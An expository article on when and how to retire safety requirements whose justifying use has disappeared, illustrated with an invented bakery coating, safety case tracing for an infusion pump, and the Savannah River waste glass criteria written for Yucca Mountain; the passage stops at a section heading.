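# Retiring safety requirements when the use that justified them disappears

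## How a safety requirement comes to depend on a use

A safety requirement is a condition that a product, plant or organisation must meet to limit harm. The people who write one usually have a particular use in mind, and part of what they write makes sense only if the product is put to that use. Often it is not, because governments cancel projects, owners sell buildings, and customers use things in ways the designers never considered. Engineers and regulators are then left with some requirements that still protect people and others that may protect nobody. Makers of nuclear waste glass faced this problem when the government cancelled the repository meant for it, and vehicle regulators face it wherever a standard was written for a human driver. It also arises in artificial intelligence, where some rules and company commitments depend on guesses about how developers would train and release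 their models.

Retiring a requirement means ending it by a recorded decision rather than letting people ignore it. A requirement normally contains several criteria, each a single testable item such as a limit, a test or a record. The requirement's rationale is the recorded reason for having it, including the assumptions behind that reason. Many of those assumptions concern the deployment context, which is the use, users, place and operating conditions the writers had in mind.

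In an invented example, a bakery company orders a coating for the walls of a new production hall, where belts will carry uncovered dough close to the walls. The company's engineers write five criteria for the coating.

| Criterion | Recorded reason | Assumption behind the reason |
|---|---|---|
| None of forty listed ingredients that could contaminate food | Flakes of coating may fall into the dough | Uncovered food passes near the walls |
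| A limit on fumes from the wet coating | Solvent vapour harms painters | People apply the coating indoors |
| Resistance to disinfectant | Crews will wash the walls every night | Washing goes on for the life of the hall |
| A moderate grade for slowing the spread of flame | The hall will contain little that burns | Steel machinery, wet floors |
| A batch number on every tin | The company can trace contaminated bread back to a faulty batch | Food leaves the hall for customers |

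Before the painters arrive, the company sells the hall to a firm that will store machine parts there in cardboard boxes. The ban on the forty ingredients is no longer justified, because there will be no dough for paint flakes to fall into. The fume limit is still needed, since painters will breathe the same vapour whatever the building is for. The ban is a use-based criterion, which means it is justified by what will happen to the product in its intended use. The fume limit is process-based because it is justified by how people make, handle, test or document the product, regardless of its later use.

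### Facts, specification and goal

Requirements engineering, the branch of software and systems engineering concerned with what a system has to achieve, has a compact notation for this kind of dependence. It comes from two software researchers, Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, who keep three sorts of statement apart. R describes what people want to be true in the world. S, the specification, describes how the machine must behave, and mentions only things that the machine can detect or control. E collects the facts about the surroundings that hold regardless of what the machine does. The three must stand in this relation:

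E, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that what is on the right can be deduced from what is on the left. Jackson and Zave call R the requirement, but safety engineers and regulators mostly use that word for conditions on the product, which belong to S. "Goal" is therefore a less confusing name for R.

Their worked example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. One goal is that entries never exceed payments. The controlling software cannot detect entries, but it receives separate signals when someone inserts a coin and when someone pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the mechanism. To get from those four events to the goal, the designer needs facts about the turnstile. Every entry follows a push, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Hydraulic damping also guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows it, and at least 10 more before the next push. Two pushes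 are therefore at least 760 milliseconds apart, so the specification can require the software to lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds once the paid entries have run out. This limit depends on the damping. If someone fits a turnstile with weaker damping, the software can still meet its specification while visitors enter without paying.

In *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, Zave summarises the framework she and Jackson published in full in 1997 by saying that, for requirements, "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". This is true for the wall coating as long as the environment includes the painters as well as the dough.

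Some of the facts in E are much more certain than others. In *From Worlds to Machines*, the Louvain computer scientist Axel van Lamsweerde separates them by kind. Some follow from natural laws, and nobody needs to plan for their failure. Others are hypotheses that could turn out false, such as the belief that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°. Still others are expectations about behaviour that the machine cannot enforce, such as that a driver who wants to move off will press the accelerator. A deployment context consists almost entirely of hypotheses and expectations, which van Lamsweerde describes as more volatile than the rest. He also requires the statements on the left to be consistent with one another, because anything can be deduced from contradictory premises, including that a product is safe.

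### What a changed fact does to a criterion

If the facts change from E to E′, a criterion that used to work can become unnecessary, insufficient or harmful.

Van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* takes two tests from earlier work by K. Yue that help with the first two of these. A specification is complete relative to a set of goals if it and the known facts together prove every goal. A requirement is pertinent if the proof of at least one goal uses it. In the warehouse, the ingredient ban is no longer pertinent to the goal of keeping coating out of food, because there is no food and E′ alone proves the goal.

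But pertinence depends on which goals somebody has listed. Suppose one of the forty ingredients is a lead compound that would harm whoever sands the walls in ten years. The engineers never listed protecting that person as a goal, because the food ban already prevented the harm. The ban is unnecessary for the other thirty-nine ingredients, but it is still needed for the lead compound, and the record doesn't show this.

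The flame criterion has the opposite problem. A moderate grade was enough for steel machines on wet floors but is too weak for stacked cardboard. S and E′ no longer prove the goal, although neither the coating nor the wording of the criterion has changed. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, gives a similar case from computer security. A password system that meets its specification may work well in an office, where staff remember their passwords and keep them private, but fail entirely in a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them.

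A criterion becomes harmful when meeting it under the new facts defeats a goal that people still hold. Van Lamsweerde's running example in *From Worlds to Machines* is an automatic handbrake whose controller releases the brake when the motor speeds up, on the assumption that the motor speeds up because the driver wants to go. Switching on the air conditioning also speeds up the motor, so on a hot day a controller that follows its specification can release the brake when the driver wants to stay put. The ban on coating ingredients can become harmful in the same way. If the only additive that would bring the coating up to the flame grade for cardboard is among the forty banned ingredients, the ban makes a warehouse fire more likely for as long as it stays in force.

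### Four ways a use can fail

The sale of the hall replaces one use with another. The new use has its own goals and facts, so somebody has to work through the relation again with E′ on the left. Just crossing items off the old list would remove the ingredient ban but miss the flame grade.

If the bakery had given up on the hall and found no buyer, the use would have been cancelled and not replaced. The use-based criteria would then have no facts to connect them to a goal. The process-based criteria might still matter, because a supplier who had already mixed the coating would have to store, move and eventually dispose of it with people near the tins.

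A postponed use is harder to handle, because the conditions that justified the requirement are expected to return. Suppose the bakery keeps the hall but delays production for two years and stores pallets there in the meantime. The ingredient ban protects nobody during the delay. But a wall coating lasts far longer than two years, so if the company switches to a cheaper product with banned ingredients, that product will still be on the walls when production starts. Whether a requirement can safely be relaxed during a delay depends on whether what is done in the meantime can be undone.

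The assumption about the use may also turn out to have been wrong from the start. For example, someone may read the drawings more carefully and find that the dough was always going to travel in closed pipes. The same misreading may also have affected the bakery's other halls, and if the engineers made the opposite mistake and assumed pipes where there were open belts, people may already have eaten the flakes. Van Lamsweerde mentions an Airbus A320 that got into serious trouble landing in the rain at Warsaw. He says the braking logic may have relied on the belief that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway, which is false when the wheels aquaplane. He says only that this belief "might have" led to the incident, but if it did, the cause was an assumption that had always been wrong for wet runways, without any change in how the aircraft was used.

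### Why a lost reason leads to a review

Van Lamsweerde writes that if an assumption stops being valid, the specifications linked to it "must change accordingly". They do need review, but "must change" is too strong, because the failed assumption invalidates only one proof that the goal holds. The goal may still hold for another reason, and a specification may also support a second goal that nobody linked to it.

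The recorded reason for putting a batch number on each tin is to trace contaminated bread, and bread is no longer involved. The number would also let the supplier find every tin from a batch mixed with too much solvent, which is a reason to keep it to protect painters. A reviewer who read only the recorded reason would miss this and remove the requirement.

Better records reduce this risk. NASA tells engineers designing systems to document all the decisions they make while developing the original concept, so that others can later judge proposed changes against them. Easterbrook makes the same case for recording assumptions. Designers sometimes rely on a fact that they know will not hold everywhere, which deliberately restricts where the system should be used, and only the written assumption records that restriction. But records omit reasons that their writers did not notice, so checking the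 coating requirement also means asking someone who has painted a hall. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of the research literature, reports that checking requirements depends heavily on knowledge of the setting.

### Keep, narrow, suspend or retire

A review can end in four ways, one of which is to keep the criterion as it stands, as reviewers would with the fume limit. If they keep it for a new reason, as with the batch number, they should write that reason down. Otherwise, the next reviewer will find a criterion that still refers to bread in a building now used for gearboxes.

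They may narrow it, which means keeping it but excepting the cases in which its reason does not hold. If the new owner rents one bay to a miller who stores flour in open bins, the ingredient ban can stay for that bay and lapse for the rest. van Lamsweerde and Letier (2003), in *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*, work through a more serious instance, the system that injects water into a nuclear reactor after a loss of coolant. In their first version the injection signal is on exactly when water pressure is below a set point called "Low". But the plant's designers also want no injection during normal start-up or cool-down, and the two goals collide whenever pressure is low in one of those phases. Van Lamsweerde and Letier resolve the conflict by weakening the first goal:

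signal on ⇔ pressure < Low and not (normal start-up or normal cool-down)

The control software cannot detect whether the plant is starting up or cooling down, so in one version of the design a human operator turns the exception on and off, pressing a "block" button on entering either phase and a "reset" button on leaving it. Safety now depends on the operator doing both correctly, and van Lamsweerde and Letier list how this could fail: the operator might press "block" at the wrong time or forget to press "reset". The flour bay has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since somebody has to notice if the miller moves the bins.

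Suspending a criterion means no longer applying it but keeping the means to restore it. During a two-year postponement, the supplier might stop testing each batch against disinfectant, as long as it keeps the test rig, the written method and a sample of every batch it sells. It could then test the samples before the first night of washing. If it scraps the rig and throws the samples away, it has effectively retired the test.

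A safety requirement can be retired when the reason for it is permanently gone and it serves no other goal. In the warehouse, the bans on thirty-nine of the forty ingredients probably qualify. Whoever makes the decision should record what changed, who checked for other reasons to keep the bans, and why the lead compound stays on the list.

An exemption can look like any of these but works differently. It permits one named party not to meet a rule that stays in force for everyone else. Suppose the ingredient ban comes from a standard that covers all twelve of the bakery's sites, and the company has kept the hall as its own warehouse. The hall's manager could ask for an exemption, which would leave the text of the standard unchanged. Or the company could amend the standard so that the ban applies only where food is uncovered, which would automatically release every hall without uncovered food.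 An exemption makes sense when the reason for the rule fails because of something peculiar to one site, and it lets the company attach conditions and monitor the results. When the reason fails for a whole class of sites, exemptions leave the rule's stated scope wrong and help only the sites that think to apply, so a company that has exempted nine of its twelve sites should probably rewrite the standard.

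### The two errors

A review can go wrong by keeping a requirement that no longer protects anyone, or by removing one that still does. Keeping the whole ingredient ban costs the warehouse owner money on every tin, and in the version with the flame-retardant additive it also reduces fire safety. The owner bears these harms from the start and has a motive to complain, although the reduced fire safety may not be noticed until there is a fire.

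Removing a requirement that still protects people tends to be less noticeable. For example, the new owner's purchasing department might find all five criteria in a document called "Coating for food production areas" and withdraw it because there is no longer any food. That would remove the ingredient ban, which is mostly right, but also the fume limit, which was listed under the same title. The department might then order a cheaper coating with twice the solvent, and none of its staff would be in the room when the painters opened the tins.

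## Tracing what a failed assumption supported

A purchasing department can easily withdraw a fume limit by mistake if only the document's title indicates the limit's purpose. To find out what a failed assumption supported, a reviewer needs a record of which goal each criterion serves and under what conditions. Many safety-critical industries keep such a record as a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

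A safety case written in prose can hide these connections. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid drew on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce and found that many safety cases did not state their assumptions, and that engineers struggled to see the knock-on effects of a change. They propose drawing the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a separate symbol for each kind of statement.

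| Element | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim that the argument has to establish | The system that shuts down a reactor responds in under 5 seconds |
| Strategy | The way a goal breaks down into smaller goals | Argue separately for each of the regulator's safety principles |
| Solution | A piece of evidence | The results of a timing analysis |
| Context | Information that sets the scope or meaning of a claim | The operating limits within which an aircraft is safe |
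| Assumption | A statement that the argument takes as true without proof | The timing analysis has the right duration for each instruction |
| Justification | The reason a step or figure is acceptable | One in a million per year is the right limit for a catastrophic hazard |

In GSN, arrows run from each goal to the smaller goals or evidence that support it. A second kind of arrow links a goal to its context and assumptions, which also apply to everything below that goal. In Jackson and Zave's relation E, S ⊢ R, the highest goals correspond to R, the lower goals about the product to S, and the context and assumptions to E. GSN also includes evidence, which the formula omits. The deployment context usually sits near the top of the diagram, so a large part of the argument depends on it.

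### Damage and recovery

Kelly and McDermid divide the response to a change into two phases. In the damage phase, engineers work out what the change has undermined, and in the recovery phase they repair the argument.

The damage phase starts when someone recognises that a fact behind the safety case has changed. This can be difficult because the system may look the same. Kelly and McDermid describe a buzzer that warns British train drivers when they pass a signal at danger. If it sounds too often, drivers may start cancelling it without thinking. The assumption that they act on the warning is then false, although nobody has altered the train.

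The engineers then mark the change in the notation by crossing out each element it contradicts, and follow the arrows from there. If they cross out a piece of evidence, they have to question every goal that relies on it, and then the goals above those. Crossing out a context item has a wider effect, because they have to question the goal beside it and everything underneath that goal as well. These rules are deliberately pessimistic. They pick out everything the change might affect, and a safety engineer decides which effects are real. Kelly and McDermid suggest recording the reason whenever the engineer decides that an element is unaffected, since a wrong decision can hide the full consequences of the change.

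Their worked example is the reactor shutdown system in the table. After the regulator has accepted the safety case, engineers discover a flaw in the software tool that produced the timing analysis, so they cross out its results. This removes the support for the claim that the worst-case response time is 2.7 seconds, and casts doubt on the claim above it, that the system always responds in under 5 seconds. But the 5-second claim also rests on tests, in which the slowest response took 2.4 seconds. Kelly and McDermid point out that this leaves a safety margin, though tests only show the slowest response the testers managed to provoke, and the original analysis had found a slower one.

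In the recovery phase, the engineers can accept a weaker argument, postpone the work, replace the timing analysis with a different kind of argument, or repeat the analysis with a corrected tool. Kelly and McDermid favour repeating it, because only the tool was at fault. For other cases, they suggest asking whether a weaker requirement, a narrower context or new evidence would make the argument hold again.

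A design change that fixes one branch of the argument may invalidate evidence in another, so the engineers also have to treat the repair as a new change and trace its effects in the same way. In the reactor example, repeating the analysis affects no other evidence, but the trace shows that the assumption about instruction times must still hold in the new analysis. The engineers then rebuild the argument from the highest damaged claim downwards. If the new worst case is 2.9 seconds, they revise the 2.7-second claim and replace the old results with the new ones.

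This process aims to restore support for claims that people still need. Anyone retiring a requirement also has to ask whether the claim it supports still matters. The same diagram helps, because the reviewer can start from a goal that has lost its purpose and work down to the requirements that serve only that goal.

### Striking out one context item

Suppose a manufacturer sells pumps that feed drugs into patients' veins, and its safety case contains the eight elements below. A hospital that bought the pumps for its wards then starts sending patients home with them. The manufacturer's safety engineer strikes out C1.

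| Element | Support | Result of striking out C1 |
|---|---|---|
| C1, context: the pump stays on a hospital ward | None needed | No longer true |
| G1, goal: the pump is safe enough for patients | G2, G3, G4 | Loses support because G2 does |
| G2, goal: somebody answers every alarm within five minutes | E1 | Loses its only support |
| G3, goal: no patient receives a drug faster than the safe maximum | E1, E2 | Still has E2 |
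| G4, goal: the pump does not carry infection from one patient to the next | G5 | Needs no support while each pump has one patient |
| G5, criterion: the casing withstands hospital disinfectant | Tests outside this fragment | Serves no live goal |
| E1, evidence: a ward trial in which nurses answered every alarm in time and corrected every wrong setting | None needed | Does not apply at home |
| E2, evidence: bench tests of a valve that limits the flow | None needed | Still applies |

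C1 belongs to G1, so all the other elements inherit it and the pessimistic rules flag all seven. The engineer then checks them one at a time. The ward trial provides no evidence about a patient's bedroom, where there are no nurses, so G2 fails and G1 fails with it. G3 also loses the ward trial but still has support, because the valve should work in a bedroom as it did on the bench, provided the tests covered the temperatures there. However, patients now have one protection against an overdose instead of two.

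The disinfectant criterion's only recorded purpose was to stop infection passing between patients, so it can probably be retired if each pump is only ever used by one patient. But the hospital may take the pump back after treatment and give it to somebody else, in which case the criterion is still needed. The diagram doesn't show whether the hospital reuses pumps, so the engineer has to ask.

The manufacturer might repair G2 by adding a transmitter that sends alarms to an on-call nurse's phone. If the transmitter's software runs on the same processor as the motor control, a fault in that software could change the dose, so the engineer would have to re-examine G3.

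A change can also make one of the remaining requirements stricter. *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) traces the removal of a backup switch from a car's powered sliding door, which must not open above 15 km/h. The door's controller checks the speed, and the backup switch cuts power to the motor. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the most demanding. Because the two safeguards were independent, the designers could split a grade C requirement into grade B for the controller and grade A for the switch. Without the switch, the controller's requirement rises to grade C and may need more testing, which a reviewer looking only for requirements to delete would miss.

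### Noticing that an assumption has failed

Engineers can only strike out a context item if they know it is false. That is easy to know when a government announces it has cancelled a project, but much harder when people gradually start using a product differently.

Leveson (2015) argues in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* that most major accidents follow a slow drift towards higher risk, and that this drift should be detectable. Industries have spent decades looking for general warning signs, such as maintenance backlogs, with little progress. She proposes deriving the signs for each system from the assumptions behind its own safety design. A Flight Safety Foundation presentation (2018) summarises the method in four steps: identify vulnerabilities, identify existing controls and assumptions, develop indicators, and plan future actions. For the pump,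 a useful indicator might be the number of pump supply deliveries to home addresses, which would start to rise before anyone told the manufacturer about home use.

Leveson's main example is the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which released a cloud of toxic gas in 1984. The plant had switched off the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical at a safe temperature. Staff then raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, which removed the chance of an early warning. An audit two years before the accident had reported many of the plant's other faults, but the company did not make sure that anyone corrected them. Someone must therefore have a duty to act on indicators. For a safety case, that person would probably have to begin the trace.

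*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a similar method, developed at the research institute RAND for US Army planners. Dewar's later book of the same name divides it into five steps. Planners list a plan's assumptions, then pick out those that are load-bearing (the plan would have to change substantially if they failed) and vulnerable (plausible events could make them fail). They then choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that warn of an assumption's failure. Finally, they plan shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails. For example, a supplier that suspends a test but keeps the test rig is hedging against the return of the original use.

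Nobody can monitor every assumption, so the choice of which ones to watch matters. Leveson distrusts choosing them by estimated probability. Boeing, for instance, assumed that a particular problem with the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 aircraft would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. Dewar asks which failures are plausible, which doesn't require a number. However, Leveson also notes that people tend to treat an event as impossible when they cannot think how it would happen, and this would distort a list of plausible failures too.

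### Components without a vehicle

Engineers design some products without knowing exactly where they will be used. A company may develop a microchip for braking systems before any car maker has decided to use it. Under ISO 26262, such a chip is a safety element out of context, and its developers should state the conditions of use they are assuming. They might assume a maximum temperature, or that another part of the vehicle will stop the vehicle safely if the chip reports a fault.

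A car maker that adopts the chip has to check these assumptions against the actual vehicle. If one is wrong, the engineers treat the mismatch as a change and analyse its effects. They may decide the difference is harmless, or they may need to change the vehicle or the chip.

This arrangement makes one organisation responsible for checking the assumptions when the car maker fits the chip, so somebody still has to watch for later changes in how people use the vehicle. It also affects who can drop a criterion. If one car maker's design makes a criterion unnecessary, the chip's supplier may still have to meet it for its other customers.

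Moving products into new settings is common. *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) covered 97 practitioners in 16 application domains. Of the 84 who answered the relevant questions, 87% had analysed the effects of reusing an existing component in a new system, and 60% had done a similar analysis when recertifying a system for a different operating context.

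### What a trace misses and what it costs

An engineer can trace only the links that somebody has recorded. If the pump's safety case had not mentioned the ward, the engineer would have had nothing to strike out, and E1 would still have looked like good evidence. Kelly and McDermid say that when a safety case leaves out its assumptions, recognising the impact of a change takes "a significant amount of detective work".

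Most engineers get little help from software when tracing the effects of a changed assumption. De la Vara and colleagues asked practitioners how they trace the effects of changes in 14 kinds of safety document. For specifications of assumptions and operating conditions, 68% did so entirely by hand, the highest share for any kind, compared with 32% for source code. The researchers find this worrying because poor management of changed assumptions had contributed to serious accidents, including the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

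Jaradat and Graydon, in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, propose that each piece of evidence carry a list of the documents and tools behind it, with their version numbers. A program could then flag an analysis as out of date if, for example, it relied on version 1.0 of a design and the current version is 1.1. They had not yet built or tested such a program. It would also miss changes that don't produce a new version of a document, as can happen when a hospital starts sending its pumps home.

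The methods that exist tend to flag too much. In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima (2021) reviewed 65 papers from 2000 to 2020 that describe 26 methods for keeping safety cases up to date, including Kelly and McDermid's. They judge 17 of the 26 likely to flag elements that a change has not affected. Most of the others avoid this by handling only narrow kinds of change or system, or by regenerating parts of the safety case. Fifteen of the 26 methods find the elements that a change affects directly but don't follow the effects through the rest of the argument.

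Cârlan and colleagues also say they know of no method that addresses a change in contextual assumptions, so engineers must check by hand every argument that depends on the assumption. This is slightly too strong, since Kelly and McDermid have a rule for context items. But their rule flags everything beneath the goal that the context belongs to, as it did with the pump, so the engineer still has to do most of the checking.

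Flagging too much is safer than flagging too little, provided that engineers have time to check everything. Kokaly and colleagues show how better records can reduce the work. In their sliding-door example, the basic method marked eight elements for revision and four for rechecking, for a total effort of 48 units on a scale where revising an item takes 2 units and rechecking one takes 1. When they linked the individual component names within each claim to the design, instead of linking the whole claim, the effort fell to 28. The effort values are invented and the example is small. A missing link could also cause the method to miss an element the change affected.

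Kokaly and colleagues also repeat an estimate that engineers spend 50 to 100 hours a year on impact analysis. It comes from *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, 2016), which is based on interviews with 14 engineers at one maker of industrial control systems, with teams in Sweden and India. The figure assumes about one analysis a week at one to two hours each. But the engineers' own estimates for an average analysis ranged from five minutes to two days, and seven of the twelve estimates listed in the paper were four hours or more. At four hours each, weekly analyses would take about 200 hours a year. The engineers also found it hard to separate impact analysis from the ordinary work of understanding and fixing a fault.

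The figure is for routine software changes, and tracing the loss of an entire deployment context could take much longer. The company's form for these analyses had twelve questions, on topics such as code, documents and tests, but none about whether the conditions of use had changed. The engineers' most common general complaint was that they or their colleagues did not see why the analyses had to be so thorough. One engineer said he had no way to tell whether his own answers were right.

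## Separating use-based from process-based criteria: nuclear waste glass

Tracing a failed assumption gives the reviewer a list of criteria that may have depended on it. The recorded reasons for those criteria may be incomplete, so the reviewer has to sort the list before deciding what to do with each criterion.

### The sorting test

The reviewer first asks who or what the criterion would still protect if the use disappeared. In the bakery example, the fume limit still protects painters, but the ban on most of the forty ingredients protects nobody. The reviewer then asks where the criterion's "number" came from, meaning whatever sets how strict the criterion is, such as a maximum concentration, how often to run a test, or how long to keep a record.

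The answers give four classes:

| Class | Who or what the criterion protects without the use | Where its number came from |
|---|---|---|
| Use-based | Nobody | The use |
| Process-based | People who make, handle, store or check the product | The way they do that work |
| Mixed | People who make, handle, store or check the product | The use |
| Without a sound basis | Possibly somebody | An estimate, a guess or a mistake |

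A criterion without a sound basis may still serve a good purpose. A speed limit outside a school protects children even if the council copied the figure from the wrong form. The council should work out a proper figure and leave the sign up in the meantime.

A product's use may determine how strict its tests, inspections and record-keeping are. These requirements are easy to misclassify as process-based because people carry them out while making the product. Suppose the supplier of the bakery's wall coating has to recalibrate its weighing scales every morning. Any coating needs accurate scales, because too little hardener leaves the walls sticky, and the painters then have to redo them and breathe the fumes again. But the bakery asked for daily instead of monthly checks because a misweighed preservative could end up in bread. When the bakery sells the hall, the supplier still has to check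 the scales, but can go back to doing so monthly.

### Glass for a repository that nobody built

Making nuclear materials for American weapons left the Savannah River Site in South Carolina with highly radioactive liquid waste in 51 underground tanks. Since 1996, operators at the site's Defense Waste Processing Facility have mixed the waste with glass-forming powder, melted it, and poured it into stainless steel canisters. *Liquid Waste System Plan Revision 24* (Chew, Jung and Wells, 2026) reports that they had filled 4,472 canisters by the end of September 2025.

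The US Department of Energy planned to bury the canisters in a repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. It applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a construction licence in 2008, but moved to withdraw the application in 2010. The canisters are still at Savannah River, and the 2026 plan doesn't cover shipping them anywhere. The department has cancelled Yucca Mountain but still intends to bury the canisters somewhere.

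By 2010 the Savannah River plant had spent years following criteria written for Yucca Mountain. Ray, Marra and Herman (2013), in *Reevaluation of Vitrified High-Level Waste Form Criteria for Potential Cost Savings*, proposed dividing them into two groups. Engineers would wait to review the criteria based on the repository until the department chose another site, and then check whether each one applied there. They might need new tests if, for example, the conditions underground were different. They could start immediately on the remaining criteria, asking whether each was still worth having given about 17 years of radioactive operation at Savannah River and further experience at a similar plant at West Valley, New York.

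This means criteria based on a repository that was no longer planned would stay in force, while criteria that never depended on it could change first. The order is sensible if disposal is only postponed. Nobody can say whether a repository-driven criterion suits the next site until that site exists, but the plant can check its own records to see whether a manufacturing check ever finds a problem. Ray and colleagues also point out that the department and its contractors deliberately designed the original programme to be cautious, because the United States had not yet vitrified radioactive waste on a large scale.

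Some of the proposed savings would leave every requirement unchanged. The department's specifications set out what the glass must achieve, while the plant's own documents describe how the plant will show that the glass meets them. As part of that evidence, the site's laboratory made a small piece of glass from a sample of each new batch of sludge (the solid part of the tank waste) before the plant processed it. By 2013 the laboratory had prepared a technical case for dropping this step, and the plant was reviewing the idea with the department.

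Ray worked for the contractor that ran the plant, and Marra and Herman worked for the laboratory that supported it. The contractor had a direct interest in cheaper production, so the judgements all three made about which criteria were unnecessary need checking against other evidence.

### Sorting the glass criteria

The table below applies the sorting test to six of the criteria. The melter limits come from Crawford, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration of Defense Waste Processing Facility (DWPF) Higher Fissile Content Glass*, and the other figures from Ray and colleagues. Neither work uses these four classes, so the last column is a judgement.

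| Criterion | What it protects without a repository | Where the number came from | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durability test: boron release below 16.70 g/L (typical result about 1 g/L) | Very little while the glass is in dry storage | A benchmark glass used to judge waste for disposal | Use-based |
| Melter limits: fully liquid above 1,050 °C, viscosity of 20 to 110 poise | The melter and the people who run it | The plant's equipment | Process-based |
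| Reporting of over 30 radionuclides for each large batch | Workers who store and move canisters | Specifications for accepting waste at the repository | Mixed |
| Canister wall of 0.95 cm, and no leak after a 7-metre drop | Workers who store and move canisters | Handling accidents, and the repository's specifications for canister size | Mixed |
| The repository programme's quality assurance rules | Anyone who relies on the plant's tests and records | The repository programme | Mixed |
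| Fissile limit of 897 g/m³ | Workers near the glass | An estimate in the licence application | Without a sound basis |

To test durability, technicians crush some of the glass, keep it in water at 90 °C for seven days, and measure how much boron and other elements have dissolved. The amounts must be at least two standard deviations below those for the benchmark glass, which gives the plant a working limit of 14.251 g/L for boron. The plant's glass normally releases less than a tenth of that.

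Whether this criterion is use-based or process-based depends on how broadly the reviewer describes the use. If the use that ended is disposal at Yucca Mountain, the criterion still protects people who live near whichever repository replaces it. But if the use that ended is disposal anywhere, it protects almost nobody, because the canisters stand in a dry building. A reviewer should therefore test a criterion against both descriptions. This one fails only the broader test, so it should stay in force as long as anyone still plans to bury the glass.

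Ray and colleagues suggest using the gap between 1 and 16.70 g/L. The plant could aim for less durable glass that still passes the test, which might let it put more waste in each canister or spend less time washing the sludge. This would not break any rule, but nobody knows how much of the gap the next repository will need. At Yucca Mountain the canisters would have been above the water table, and a wetter site might depend more on the glass.

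The plant would need the melter limits even if the glass were not meant for disposal, because glass that starts to crystallise at too high a temperature can leave solids in the melter, and molten glass that is too thick will not pour properly. The limits are still open to review. PNNL (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory) examined the requirements for glass at the Hanford site in Washington State and found that processing requirements imposed by the operating plant can have a major effect on cost. It listed the crystallisation limit and the durability requirement among those that deserved further study.

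Radionuclide reporting consists of more than thirty criteria, which the reviewer can sort individually. Some radionuclides matter during storage because of the heat they produce. Chew and colleagues say that unusually hot canisters may have to stay in positions where canisters aren't stacked. Other radionuclides produce little heat and matter mainly because they could reach groundwater thousands of years after burial. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fewer radionuclides and estimating more from other measurements or past results. But they don't expect to cut the chemical analyses, which the plant needs to get the glass recipe right.

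Ray and colleagues describe a canister with a wall 0.342 cm thick instead of 0.95 cm, which would hold about 4% more glass. A 2011 engineering study concluded that it would survive the 7-metre drop without leaking and still fit through a 64 cm cylindrical opening afterwards. As a reason to consider a different canister material, they also note that the repository's safety analyses did not rely on the canister to contain the waste. This shows that a thinner wall would probably be adequate in the repository, but not that it would be adequate in the storage building. Without a repository, the steel has to last for an unknown number of extra decades, and Ray and colleagues list the thinner wall's corrosion among the questions still to settle. Losing the repository may therefore make the wall thickness criterion more important.

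Any nuclear plant needs quality assurance rules to ensure that calculations are checked and records are reliable. Savannah River already had a programme that followed NQA-1, the American standard for quality assurance at nuclear facilities, and the repository programme added its own rules, known as RW-0333P. Ray and colleagues suggested reviewing whether NQA-1 and the department's other quality rules would be enough without RW-0333P. But ten years later the laboratory was still applying RW-0333P to work that affected the glass, as Johnson (2023) notes in *Evaluation of Glass Density to Support the Estimation of Fissile Mass Loadings*. One argument for keeping it is that the operator of a future repository may want proof that the records meet its own standard, and nobody can witness a test after it has been done.

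### How an estimate became a limit

Fissile atoms can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The plant counts two kinds of uranium and two of plutonium as fissile. If too many of these atoms collect in one place under the wrong conditions, a chain reaction can start, which engineers call criticality. Some control on fissile material therefore makes sense in the plant, in the storage building and in a repository.

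The figure of 897 grams per cubic metre began as part of a projection, not as a control. In August 2007 the site sent the Yucca Mountain project, in reply to a request, a projection of what its glass would contain. According to Ray and colleagues, the site warned against using the projection for environmental modelling or accident analysis. The projection also left out plutonium that might come from other work at the site.

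The 2008 licence application nevertheless cited 897 g/m³, the estimated fissile concentration in Savannah River's canisters, as evidence that the glass was safe. The concentration was about a tenth of the lowest relevant limit in the American standard for preventing criticality, so the application concluded that individual canisters needed no further analysis. In August 2008 the department ordered the site's contractor to keep the glass at or below 897 g/m³ so that it would stay within the application's estimate.

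This affected the next batch, Sludge Batch 5, almost immediately. To stay under the limit, the plant had to keep waste to at most 37% of the glass by weight, and it aimed for 33% to allow for measurement uncertainty. At 33%, the same amount of waste produces about 12% more glass than at 37%.

Ray and colleagues call the limit "arbitrary" and say it has no sound technical basis. Crawford and colleagues say instead that it came from the department's contract direction and from a revision of its specifications, which relied on the criticality analysis for the repository's operating period. The two accounts are compatible, although the second sounds more like a description of a safety limit. If analysts assume 897 g/m³ and find that the repository is safe, they show that 897 is acceptable, but not that 898 is dangerous.

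The 2008 order also had a practical reason. Keeping the glass at or below 897 g/m³ meant the department would not have to explain to the regulator why its canisters contained more fissile material than its application described. That reason disappeared when the department gave up the application.

The limit stayed in force even though the application it came from had been abandoned, so the plant had to keep showing that it complied. The plant could estimate the fissile concentration from the amount of iron in the glass, but it also needed to know the glass's density. For Sludge Batch 5 and most of the batches after it, the laboratory supplied a density based on measurements. The laboratory later developed a formula to avoid the experimental work, and for Sludge Batch 10 Johnson evaluated about 2.4 million possible glass compositions to find a safely high density.

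### The cost of keeping 897

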